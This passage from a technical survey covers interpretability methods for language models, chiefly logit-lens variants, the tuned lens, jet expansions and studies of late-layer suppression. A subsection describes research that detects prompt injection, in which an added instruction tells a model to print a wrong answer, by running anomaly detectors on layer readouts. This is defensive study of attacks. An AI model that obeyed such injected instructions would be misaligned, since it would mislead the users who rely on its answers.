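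Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this happening in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a hidden size of 512. To track how much of a component's output b remained in a later hidden state a, they used the projection ratio:

projection ratio = (a · b) / (length of b)²

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means none of it is left along that direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where attention reduced it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads consistently wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 91% of the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues removed that output from the six heads' input, the ratio stayed at 0.91. This shows that the six heads were responding to the first head's output rather than opposing it by coincidence.

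The team then wrote prompts for which attribution would mislead. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly preferred "bottom" to "top", and the first-layer head appeared to contribute to that choice. When Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its score in favour of "bottom" barely changed, so the head could not have been using the sentence about the cupboard. Other heads with high scores responded strongly to the same replacement. The demonstration covers one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how often erasure happens elsewhere. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the results with activation patching.

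Ablation tests a component's influence more directly, but it can understate what the component contributed in the original run, because other components may compensate for its removal and leave the output almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues found "backup name movers", heads that take over when the main name movers are removed. A large attribution score and a small ablation effect can therefore both be correct when a component supplied the answer but the model had another way to reach it.

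### Sparse autoencoder features

Geva and colleagues could identify no theme in many of their lists, and a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders are intended to separate these features. They are small networks trained on the hidden states of a frozen model to rebuild each state h from a few vectors in a much larger dictionary:

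h ≈ constant + sum of a_j · f_j

Here f_j is the vector for feature j, and a_j is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. Researchers can train an autoencoder on almost any internal vector, including the residual stream, the output of a layer's attention or feed-forward part, and the activations of its neurons (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026).

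Researchers can read a feature from the residual stream the same way as a value vector, by computing W_U · f_j and sorting the scores. If a toy feature were (1, −1), Paris would be at the top of its list and "the" at the bottom. Features trained on neuron activations have one entry per neuron, so researchers must multiply them by the feed-forward layer's second matrix before applying W_U.

The resulting list describes the feature's direct effect on the output. The texts that activate the feature are separate evidence and may not match the list. For example, a feature that detects a question might favour words that usually begin an answer. A feature in an early layer may act mainly through later components, so its token list can look meaningless even if the feature has a clear role.

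### Gradients as tokens

The unembedding matrix can also decode the changes that training makes to a model. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, began with the gradient of a weight matrix W, which shows how the loss responds to each weight. For a prompt of n tokens,

gradient of W = sum of x_iᵀ · δ_i over the n positions

Here x_i is the row vector that enters W at position i, and δ_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output there. Each term has rank one, so the rank of W's gradient can't exceed n. W's gradient is practical to read because a short prompt produces only a few pairs of vectors, even when W has thousands of rows.

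At the last layer, ignoring normalisation, the slope δ is a sum of class vectors, each weighted by the slope of the loss with respect to its token's logit. With Paris as the target, δ in the toy example is (−0.44, 0.42), as before. Decoding it gives −0.88 for Paris, −0.02 for Rome, 0.02 for "blue" and 0.84 for "the". Paris scores lowest, but training subtracts δ, so Katz and colleagues looked at the bottom of the list to find the tokens that an update would promote.

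The experiments ran single updates on GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, using 100 prompts that gave each model a new answer to learn. One example trained GPT-2 small to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". Across most layers, the gradient decoded to "Paris" or to related words such as "Macron". The early layers were harder to interpret, as they are with the ordinary logit lens.

Katz and colleagues describe a gradient update to a feed-forward layer as "imprint and shift". The update to the first matrix adds or subtracts copies of the layer's current input, which changes how strongly its neurons respond to similar inputs. The update to the second matrix shifts its value vectors towards the class vector of the target token. Training therefore adds class vectors to them, which helps explain why value vectors can be read as tokens. But the analysis covers only single updates with plain gradient descent,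 whereas full training takes many steps, generally uses other optimisers, and also changes the class vectors.

To test the explanation, the team skipped backpropagation and added the target's class vector directly to one feed-forward matrix, weighted by the layer's input at the last position. Across 1,000 edits to the largest GPT-2 model, this was about as successful as established editing methods at producing the new answer to the original prompt. It was worse than one of them, ROME, at producing the new answer to paraphrases of the prompt and at leaving other facts unchanged. The edit may therefore have pushed the model towards a particular word more than it changed what the model had stored.

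### Jet expansions

The logit lens and direct logit attribution both rewrite the model's final calculation, and Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, place them in a common framework. A jet is a version of the Taylor series, which approximates a function near a chosen point from its value and slopes there. At order zero it uses only the value, and at order one it adds a straight-line correction:

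order zero: W_U · norm(h_l)

order one: W_U · [norm(h_l) + D_l · (h_L − h_l)]

Here D_l contains the slopes of the normalisation at the earlier state h_l, and h_L is the final state. The order-zero formula is the logit lens. Chen and colleagues call the higher-order versions iterative jet lenses. Their joint jet lens instead expands around the components' separate outputs and gives them weights that add up to one. Direct logit attribution is related to the order-zero joint jet lens.

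On GPT-Neo 2.7B, one of the models where the original logit lens fails, the iterative lens gave more meaningful words at higher orders. Across several GPT models, the expanded logits had average cosine similarities near 1 with the real ones over 100 sentences. This agreement is weaker evidence about early layers than it might seem, because the order-one formula uses h_L, which already includes everything the later layers added. In the toy model without normalisation, that formula would restore the missing (1.0, −0.5) and return the exact final logits from any layer.

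The framework can also isolate a path through selected components and calculate its scores for every possible input token. The simplest path goes straight from the embedding to the output, as in Elhage and colleagues' transformer with no layers, and gives a table of which token tends to follow which. Paths through a single feed-forward layer showed that some of these layers have specialised roles. For example, one in OLMo-7B favours adding "-ing" to the current token.

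Chen and colleagues checked some of these roles by ablation. Removing heads from the first layer of OLMo-7B always lowered the logits of the phrases associated with them, but the drop ranged from 0.157 for a head linked to mathematical text to 0.0001 for one linked to "into account". They suggest that several components may support the same phrase, so removing one has little effect. They also left some possible paths out of the analysis.

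Chen and colleagues also compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which developers had trained further to avoid harmful replies. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, the score dropped from 21.25 to zero, but the total probability of toxic word pairs in the jet tables barely changed, from 0.0345 to 0.0338. They conclude that the chat model still contains toxic associations. With the most provocative prompts, it did produce toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. The word-pair result is limited evidence, because the tables cover only short paths through the network and would not show changes in how attention and the other layers use context.

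The pieces of an expansion add up to the model's output only when a remainder is included, and this remainder can be large. The expansion also depends on the chosen points, order and weights, so two analyses can divide the same prediction differently. Chen and colleagues therefore present jets as a way to rewrite a model's computation into readable parts, with a remainder whose size has to be measured in each case.

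## The tuned lens and other trained readouts, 2023 to 2026

Jet expansions correct the logit lens by calculation, but a correction can also be learned from data. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues trained a small map for each layer and called the resulting readout the tuned lens. They designed it so that it would work on models where the logit lens fails.

### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half of the layers of BLOOM, a multilingual model with a vocabulary of more than 250,000 tokens, and of the 125-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT. Depending on the model, the method can therefore show the input token instead of a prediction.

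The lens's probabilities can be biased even where its words look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution at each layer over many positions in many texts, and compared it with the average of the model's final distributions. An early layer that has extracted little from a prompt will make vague guesses, but these could still match the final distributions on average. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, however, the KL divergence between the two averages was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers (one bit is about 0.69 of the natural-logarithm units used so far). By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

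This bias affects how we can interpret changes in the readouts from layer to layer. If the lens always gives "the" too little probability at layer 10, we can predict a later rise without seeing the prompt, so that rise can't be treated as the model changing its prediction in response to evidence.

The coordinates of the hidden states also drift with depth. A covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. In Pythia 12B, layers farther apart had less similar covariance matrices. Two coordinates with very high variance, which first appeared at layer 4, dominated the comparison, but the gradual drift remained after the team removed them. The last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it, and W_U is trained to decode only that layer.

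### One learned map per layer

To stand in for the later updates that the logit lens leaves out, Belrose and colleagues first added a learned vector b_l to each layer's hidden state. This can undo a constant offset, such as the shift of (−2, −2) in the earlier example, but not a change of coordinates. For that they added a learned square matrix A_l:

probabilities at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

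They call the pair A_l and b_l the layer's translator. A map of this form, a matrix plus a constant, is called affine. Training one takes three steps, repeated over many batches of text:

1. Run the frozen model and record the hidden state h_l and the final distribution at each position.
2. Pass h_l through the translator, the model's own final normalisation and W_U.
3. Compute KL(final‖lens) and adjust A_l and b_l to reduce it, leaving the model unchanged.

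The translator is trained to match the model's own output distribution rather than to predict the token that came next in the text. If the model is going to answer "Rome" when the correct answer is "Paris", the translator learns to predict "Rome". Alain and Bengio's probes were instead trained to predict the correct labels.

Every translator starts as the identity map, so the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens before training. Training lasted 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total. The translators were trained on held-out text from each model's own training data where available, and on text from the Pile, a large public collection, for BLOOM and GPT-2. The models had up to 20 billion parameters. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

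Keeping W_U fixed keeps the translators fairly small. For the largest GPT-2, A_l has 1,600 × 1,600 weights, or 2.56 million, while training a new unembedding matrix instead would take about 80 million weights per layer. The team found that training a new unembedding matrix took considerably longer and often gave worse predictions.

### A rotated hidden state

Suppose that after "The capital of France is", an early layer of the toy model holds (−0.5, 1.5). The later layers give this state a quarter turn, which changes (x, y) into (y, −x), so the final state is (1.5, 0.5) as before. The logit lens ignores the turn, but a translator with b = (0, 0) and the matrix

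A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]

reproduces it. The first row of A selects the second coordinate, 1.5, and the second row reverses the sign of the first coordinate, giving 0.5.

| Token | Logit, logit lens | Probability, logit lens | Logit, tuned lens | Probability, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | −1 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Rome | 1 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.24 |
| the | 3 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.09 |
| blue | −1 | 0.02 | −2 | 0.004 |

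Before training, KL(final‖lens) is 2.46 for this prompt. With the matrix above it is zero.

A learned constant could also correct this one prompt, because adding (2, −1) turns (−0.5, 1.5) into (1.5, 0.5). But the same constant would fail on a prompt with the early state (−1.5, 0.5). The matrix's quarter turn is right for both prompts and takes this second state to (0.5, 1.5), where "the" ranks first. Adding the constant would give (0.5, −0.5), where Paris ranks first and "the" last.

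The later layers of a real model are nonlinear rather than a single fixed rotation, and their attention sublayers bring in information from other positions that the translator doesn't receive. The trained translator is the affine map that best approximates these layers on average over the training text.

### Fit, bias and transfer

The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth in Pythia and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and it also had lower perplexity in the other model families. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, it was also much less biased and its readouts became interpretable at much earlier layers, although both methods kept the model's last layer in the decoder. Belrose and colleagues tested the smallest BLOOM model with and without its last layer, and the tuned lens did better in both cases.

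A translator trained on one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest increase in loss. The increase was larger where the layers' covariance matrices were less alike (rank correlation −0.78). This supports the explanation that the translators correct for drifting coordinates.

Translators trained on one model also worked on a fine-tuned version of it. The team trained one set on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and used both to read Vicuna. On general text, LLaMA's translators raised the KL divergence from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte compared with Vicuna's own. On conversations between users and an assistant, the two sets did not differ significantly. If this holds for other models, researchers could use the same lens throughout a model's fine-tuning, but the test covers only one pair of models.

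The benefits were less clear when the team used translators to turn weights into token lists, as Geva and colleagues had done with W_U alone. They scored each list by how similar its tokens were in meaning. The tuned lens raised the scores for a small Pythia model, but it also raised them for randomly shuffled weights. The score gap between real and shuffled weights widened for only five of the eight kinds of weights or directions they tested, and preliminary tests on larger models showed much less improvement.

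In OPT 125M, they also switched off the 20 value vectors with the most toxic token lists. The rate of toxic completions fell from 0.50 to 0.39 when they chose the vectors with the tuned lens, and to 0.43 when they used the logit lens. The rate did not change significantly in four other models.

### Does the lens read a prediction or make one?

A translator that matches the final output well may be using information that the model has not yet turned into a prediction. Suppose an early state records only that the sentence asks for the capital of France, and a later feed-forward part retrieves "Paris". In the training text, such states regularly lead to "Paris" at the output, so A_l can learn to map the direction for France to the one for Paris. The readout would then rank "Paris" first before the model has retrieved it. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address the related problem of probes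 that memorise labels. Training on the model's own output does not prevent either shortcut.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same directions as the model, using a method they call causal basis extraction. They defined the influence of a direction v on the lens as

influence of v = average of KL(lens(h)‖lens(h with v erased))

Erasing a direction v means replacing the state's component along v with that component's average over a dataset. Setting the component to zero could give misleading results, because a component that is always large may act as a constant that the model depends on. The method searches for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. The team then erased the same directions from the model's hidden states, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the final output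 changed.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction strongly affected the lens but only weakly affected the model. Erasing any direction that barely affected the lens still changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

The team also tested whether the lens and the model respond in the same way when a hidden state changes. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions and replaced a state's components along them with those from another text. They then compared the resulting changes in the lens's distribution and the model's output. These changes were more alike at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

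These results are good evidence that the lens does not rely on cues the model ignores, but they don't show when the model forms its prediction. In the example above, erasing the direction for France would remove "Paris" from both the lens's readout and the model's final answer, so the lens would pass both tests even though its translator had connected France to Paris before the model did.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also raises the concern that translators fitted to the final output may obscure intermediate steps. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites the Jacobian lens paper for evidence that the tuned lens tends to skip from the prompt to the final answer when a question requires an unstated intermediate step.

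### Detecting prompt injection

Some uses of the tuned lens need only a consistent difference between readouts, whatever its cause. One is detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts text that tells a model to disregard its instructions. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B prompts from nine question-answering and classification tasks, with and without an added instruction to print a particular wrong answer, and recorded the log-probability of every answer option at every layer. They trained two standard anomaly detectors on only the records from normal prompts, then tested them on a mixture of normal and attacked prompts.

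The table shows selected results for one detector, the local outlier factor, which looks for points in unusually sparse regions. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked prompt as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The baseline uses no lens and measures how unusual a middle-layer hidden state is.

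| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Hidden-state baseline | Model's score, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |

The tuned lens was perfect or nearly perfect on five of the nine tasks, but the baseline was perfect on the same five. The tuned lens clearly beat the baseline only on ARC-Challenge, so most of the signal is available without decoding into tokens. Every attack used the same wording apart from the wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detectors would work on a different attack.

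### Depth and difficulty

Baldock and colleagues had measured prediction depth in image networks. With the tuned lens, it is the layer after which the top answer stops changing. Belrose and colleagues compared each example's prediction depth with how long Pythia 12B took to learn that example. The model's developers had released 143 versions of it, saved at even intervals during training, so the team could find the point in training after which its answer to an example no longer changed.

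The model's predictions also tended to settle at deeper layers for examples it learned late in training. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all 11 tasks reported, from 0.16 on RTE to 0.66 on PiQA, and it was higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. On QQP, a set of paired questions, the correlations had opposite signs, 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

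Depth is less useful for predicting whether a single answer is wrong, although wrong answers do tend to settle later. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens on five models, including Llama 3 8B. Of its correlations between prediction depth and wrong answers, 97% were positive but 80% were below 0.3.

### Linear shortcuts between layers

At the same time as the tuned lens, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, trained maps that imitate later hidden states instead of the output distribution. For any two layers l and m, with m the later one, they used linear regression to find the matrix A that minimises

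sum of ‖A h_l − h_m‖² over the training examples

If m is the last layer, applying the model's final step to A h_l, with no added constant, gives a readout. Fitting A by regression takes much less computation than the gradient training used for the tuned lens, and m can also be a middle layer.

The two objectives weight errors differently. Squared error gives the toy model's two steps, (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), the same penalty as errors in the final state, because they are equally long. KL divergence penalises the second much more, because only that one greatly changes the probabilities. Yom Din and colleagues left a direct comparison with the tuned lens to later work.

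They fitted the maps on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, using one random position from each. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the readout's top token at early layers matched the model's final choice 28–45% of the time. Up to layer 44, the match rate was more than 20% higher than with unmodified hidden states. Fitting the GPT-2 maps on Wikipedia and testing them on news text, or the reverse, reduced precision by 5.5% in one case and 8% in the other, so the maps mostly reflected general features of the model.

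The maps made an even larger difference for BERT, whose early layers had given almost unreadable predictions of a hidden word. The researchers checked the top five tokens at every layer for 50 sentences and judged 85.4% of the tokens grammatically plausible with the maps, compared with 52.8% without them.

Better early predictions can also save computation. The model can stop at an early layer once the top token is far enough ahead of the second-ranked one. With this rule, the maps let a 24-layer GPT-2 skip an average of 3.3 layers while matching its full output 95% of the time, compared with 1.4 layers using unmodified hidden states. BERT skipped 4.8 layers with the maps and 3.5 without them.

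Yom Din and colleagues then replaced only parts of the skipped layers with linear maps. Replacing attention did the least damage, even though the replacement had no access to other positions. They suggest that the early layers often gather the context the model needs. That would help explain why a map applied to one hidden state can approximate so much of the later layers' computation.

*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) shrinks the maps by passing each hidden state through a bottleneck with 1% as many dimensions. For a hidden state of 1,600 numbers, the two narrow matrices have 51,200 weights in total, compared with 2.56 million for a full matrix.

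### Predicting tokens further ahead

A hidden state may also contain information about tokens beyond the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model should predict "New" and then, once "New" is part of the text, "York". Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to predict "York" from the hidden state at "in". They worked with GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, and compared several methods:

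- A linear map from the state at "in" to the final state at the next position, which the model's own final step then decodes.
- A linear map straight to the scores of all tokens.
- A transplant, which inserts the state into an unrelated prompt such as a request to say more about something and lets the remaining layers run.
- A transplant into a learned prompt of ten vectors, which the team trained to bring out the later tokens.

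The learned prompt predicted the token after next with just over 48% accuracy at layer 14, its best layer. At that layer, the linear maps were right about a quarter of the time. A simple table of which token tends to follow which scored 20.1%. Pal and colleagues therefore needed the model's own later layers to recover most of what they found in the state, because a linear map of the kind the tuned lens uses could not extract it.

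The 48% figure covers only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, which are probably easier than average. The learned-prompt method also adds the tokens in between to the input, so the model can use "New" as well as the transplanted state when it predicts "York". Accuracy rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%.

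Accuracy was highest at the last layer for the next token, but in the middle layers for the token after that. This fits the idea that the last layers are specialized for predicting the next token and retain less of other information. A tuned lens would not show that other information, because it is trained only on the distribution for the next token.

### Later uses and restrictions

Researchers still use the translators released with the tuned lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied them to GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common in English Wikipedia more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the output. Later layers replaced around 80% of these early choices. The team concludes that the model begins with statistical guesses and refines them as it takes in more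 context.

Another possible explanation is that the frequent tokens in early readouts come from the translator's training rather than from the model's early layers. If a hidden state contained nothing useful, the translator with the lowest loss would ignore it and return the average of the model's final distributions, in which common tokens have the highest probabilities. Gupta and colleagues ran ablations on the lens to check that the readouts reflect information in the early layers.

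They also tested one of their findings without the lens. When Pythia answered multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens showed the valid options, A to D, moving into the top ranks by the middle layers. The team then replaced the hidden state with one from a task whose answers were "positive" and "negative". Pythia still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. The change came at about the depth the lens had indicated, which is stronger evidence than the readouts alone.

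For newer models, researchers have to train their own translators. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trained them for versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 with 8 or 9 billion parameters, again using about 65 million tokens. It counts a token as present if it ranks in the top 100 at any layer in either of two positions, a test that many tokens could pass. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) relies mainly on the logit lens and uses the tuned lens to check whether its results depend on that choice.

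The translator can also correct the scores of individual components. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) multiplies an attention head's output by A_l before comparing it with a token's class vector. This accounts for drifting coordinates, but a head still scores low if its output points towards the answer only after a later feed-forward part transforms it.

A closer match to the final output does not help for every purpose. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B at which to add a steering vector, a direction meant to change the model's behaviour. The layer chosen with the logit lens was the best, or nearly as good, for four of five groups of tasks. With the tuned lens, this was true only for geography. For analogies, the tuned lens led to layer 21, where steering achieved 8% of the best result,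 instead of layer 24. The paper attributes this to the added vector reaching the output through the model's own final step, with no translator to correct it. The tuned lens could be far better for detecting information. At one layer of Qwen, it raised the readability score for geography from 0.002 to 0.576.

Translators trained on text positions may also be of little use at other positions. *LatentLens* (2026) trained such translators for four language models connected to image encoders and used them to read the positions that hold parts of an image. The share of interpretable readouts rose from 7.1% to 8.9% for one pairing of model and encoder and fell for the other three.

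Some studies use a restricted version of the method, which can change what a negative result means. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, the average differences between a model's hidden states with and without worked examples of a task. Adding one to Llama 3.1 8B made it name the right capital for 88% of countries. Without the added vector, the right capital was among the logit lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. Of 14 such gaps across six models, 13 remained when Nadaf used trained translators.

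Those translators could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, and they were fitted to the final hidden state by squared error. In the toy example, such a translator can't undo the quarter turn for every state, because it can't move a value from one coordinate to the other. So the result doesn't show that a full tuned lens would fail. Nadaf also trained a small nonlinear network as a probe and used a control task to detect memorised labels. The probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so in at least half, the hidden states contained information that the simpler readouts had missed.

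## Answers that appear early and change late, 2022 to 2026

A language model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though a middle layer's readout favours the right one. Similarly, Kaya and colleagues' image networks classified some pictures correctly at an earlier layer and wrongly at the end. In both cases, a correct early readout doesn't prove that the network had settled on the answer, so it matters whether researchers also changed something inside the network and measured the effect on its output.

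### Prompts with wrong examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied how models copy mistakes from their prompts. They gave each model demonstrations, which are worked examples of a classification task, followed by a new input to classify. In some prompts, all the demonstrations had correct labels. In others, the team rotated the labels, so that every vegetable might be labeled "sport" and every sport "animal". A model that follows this pattern answers "sport" for "beet".

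The study covered 14 text classification datasets and 11 models. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with rotated labels than with correct ones, and 15 points lower with random labels. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the rotated label more often as the number of demonstrations grew, so it was copying the pattern and not just making random errors.

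The team then used the logit lens to measure accuracy at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the demonstrations were right or wrong. The two accuracies diverged at what the team calls the critical layers, which were nearly the same across datasets. In GPT-J, they diverged between layers 13 and 14 of 28 for all but two datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with rotated ones.

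The logit lens at layer 16 gives the output of a model with every later layer removed. The team also tried removing just the attention parts of the late layers, or just the feed-forward parts. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

| Model | Labels in prompt | Full model | Late layers removed | Late attention removed | Late feed-forward removed |
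|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Rotated | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | Rotated | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | Correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | Rotated | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

In GPT-J, removing only the late attention helped as much as removing the whole late layers. This makes sense if the error comes from copying, because only attention can bring in a label from an earlier position. In GPT-NeoX, none of the removals clearly helped with rotated labels.

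To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues scored how much attention each one paid to the labels of demonstrations from the same class as the new input:

score = attention to same-class labels − (attention to other labels) / (number of labels − 1)

With three possible labels, an attention head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of other vegetables and 0.2 on the remaining labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. Scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

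That was only a correlation, so the team tested for a causal effect by setting the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads to zero. They had chosen the heads on a small artificial dataset, but removing them also narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and rotated prompts on the 14 real datasets, by an average of 38.9%. Accuracy on correct prompts fell by an average of 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect. Direct logit attribution on the artificial dataset also showed that the five heads raised the rotated label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while the difference for random sets of five heads averaged −0.04.

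This is good evidence that the five heads contribute to the copying, though more than half of the gap remained. Zeroing a head can itself do damage, so Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing its output with its average output instead.

### What the early accuracy measures

It is less clear that GPT-J had "decided" on the right label at layer 16, because the accuracy figures are calibrated. With two labels, this means that a label counts as chosen when its probability is above its own median across the dataset. If the median for "True" is 0.65 and a layer gives it a probability of 0.60 on some input, that input counts as "False", even though "True" is still the more likely label. Calibration removes a constant preference for one label, which is useful when early readouts favour common tokens, but it also means a layer can score well without ever ranking the right label first. Without calibration,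 early accuracy was noisier and sometimes no better than chance, though the late decline still appeared on most datasets.

Early accuracy also depended on the label words. When the team replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a film review task, early readouts under wrong demonstrations did no better than chance. The early layers may therefore have linked favorable reviews to the word "Positive" without using the task set by the prompt. The rise and fall in accuracy under wrong demonstrations also depended on the prompt format, appearing in 10 of 15 formats for the same reviews.

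Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens works poorly. On SICK, a three-label task about pairs of sentences, accuracy with wrong demonstrations peaked at about 40–45% in an early layer and fell to chance at the output. This extends the pattern to more models, but the team only observed it, without removing any heads.

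### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for a similar late change in letter counting, which is surprisingly hard for language models. They tested 12 Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the base models scored close to the 33% expected by chance. The Qwen and Gemma base models answered "1" to almost everything, while the Llama models spread their answers evenly. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones did little better.

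The team trained a linear probe for each letter and layer to recover the count from the hidden state. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers of every model, even on words not used in training. The probes could also recover the count when the model's own answer was wrong. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5 3B stayed below 80%, apparently because some of the information didn't reach that position.

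Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks, because a probe can't have memorised words it never saw. But if the hidden state for "apple" holds a separate signal for each "p", a linear probe can still add the signals and return 2, even if the model never added them.

The evidence for suppression comes from the logit lens. On about 100 prompts that each model got wrong, the team tracked the gap between two probabilities:

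gap = p(model's final answer) − p(correct count)

The gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5 3B, the final layer's attention added about 9 percentage points to it, its feed-forward part 8, and the previous layer's feed-forward part 4. In Llama 3.2 3B, the final feed-forward part added about 7.5 points, almost all of the increase. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress the correct count.

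However, the gap can widen without any suppression. Suppose the correct count is "2", and an earlier layer gives both "1" and "2" a probability of 0.02. If the output gives "1" a probability of 0.50 and "2" a probability of 0.20, the gap has grown from 0 to 0.30, even though the correct count has become ten times as probable. The gap at the output is also always positive, because the team selected only prompts where the most probable answer was wrong.

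The team did intervene, using activation patching. They paired a prompt about the a's in "apple" with one about the a's in "ada", copied hidden states from the first run into the second, and measured how far the preference for "1", the right answer for "apple", returned:

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit of the first prompt's right answer minus the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers. "Clean" is the first run, "corrupted" is the second, and "patched" is the second with a state copied in. One head in Qwen's final layer had a restored share of about −10% to −15%, so copying in its output from the "apple" run made the right answer less likely.

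This supports the claim of suppression for one head but not for the final feed-forward parts. The patching also used only pairs in which the model preferred the right answer on the first prompt, whereas the lens analysis used prompts the models got wrong. The most direct test would be to remove the suspected components and check whether the model then gives the right count. Datta and colleagues did not do this, so their causal evidence is weaker than that for GPT-J's copying heads.

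### Decodable and decided

A readout can suggest that the model has settled on an answer when it hasn't. If Qwen's middle layers favoured "1" for every word, the readout would be right on a third of the balanced prompts. Those matches would look like early correct answers but reflect only a bias toward a common token.

A model's answer can also be fixed before it appears in the readout. For example, the toy model's hidden states could have a third coordinate with zero weight in all four class vectors. If two prompts reach the middle layer with the states (0.5, 1.0, 1) and (0.5, 1.0, −1), the logit lens gives the same readout for both, with "the" at 0.50 and Paris at 0.18. If the next layer adds (1.0, −0.5, 0) when the third coordinate is positive and nothing when it is negative, the first prompt ends with Paris on top and the second with "the". The third coordinate determines the answer without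 affecting the middle-layer readout, but activation patching would reveal its role.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found that comparing hidden states directly can mislead too. They studied words with two meanings, such as "bank", in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. A word's hidden states in two different sentences were furthest apart in the middle layers and grew more alike near the end, but the predictions decoded from them differed most in the final layers. Swapping late states between sentences changed the model's output accordingly, so the small remaining differences still determined the prediction.

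Those differences may not all be about meaning. One of the sentence pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". A left-to-right model processes "bank" before "river" or "money", so its predictions at "bank" may differ because of the grammar of the preceding words.

### Stopping at an early layer

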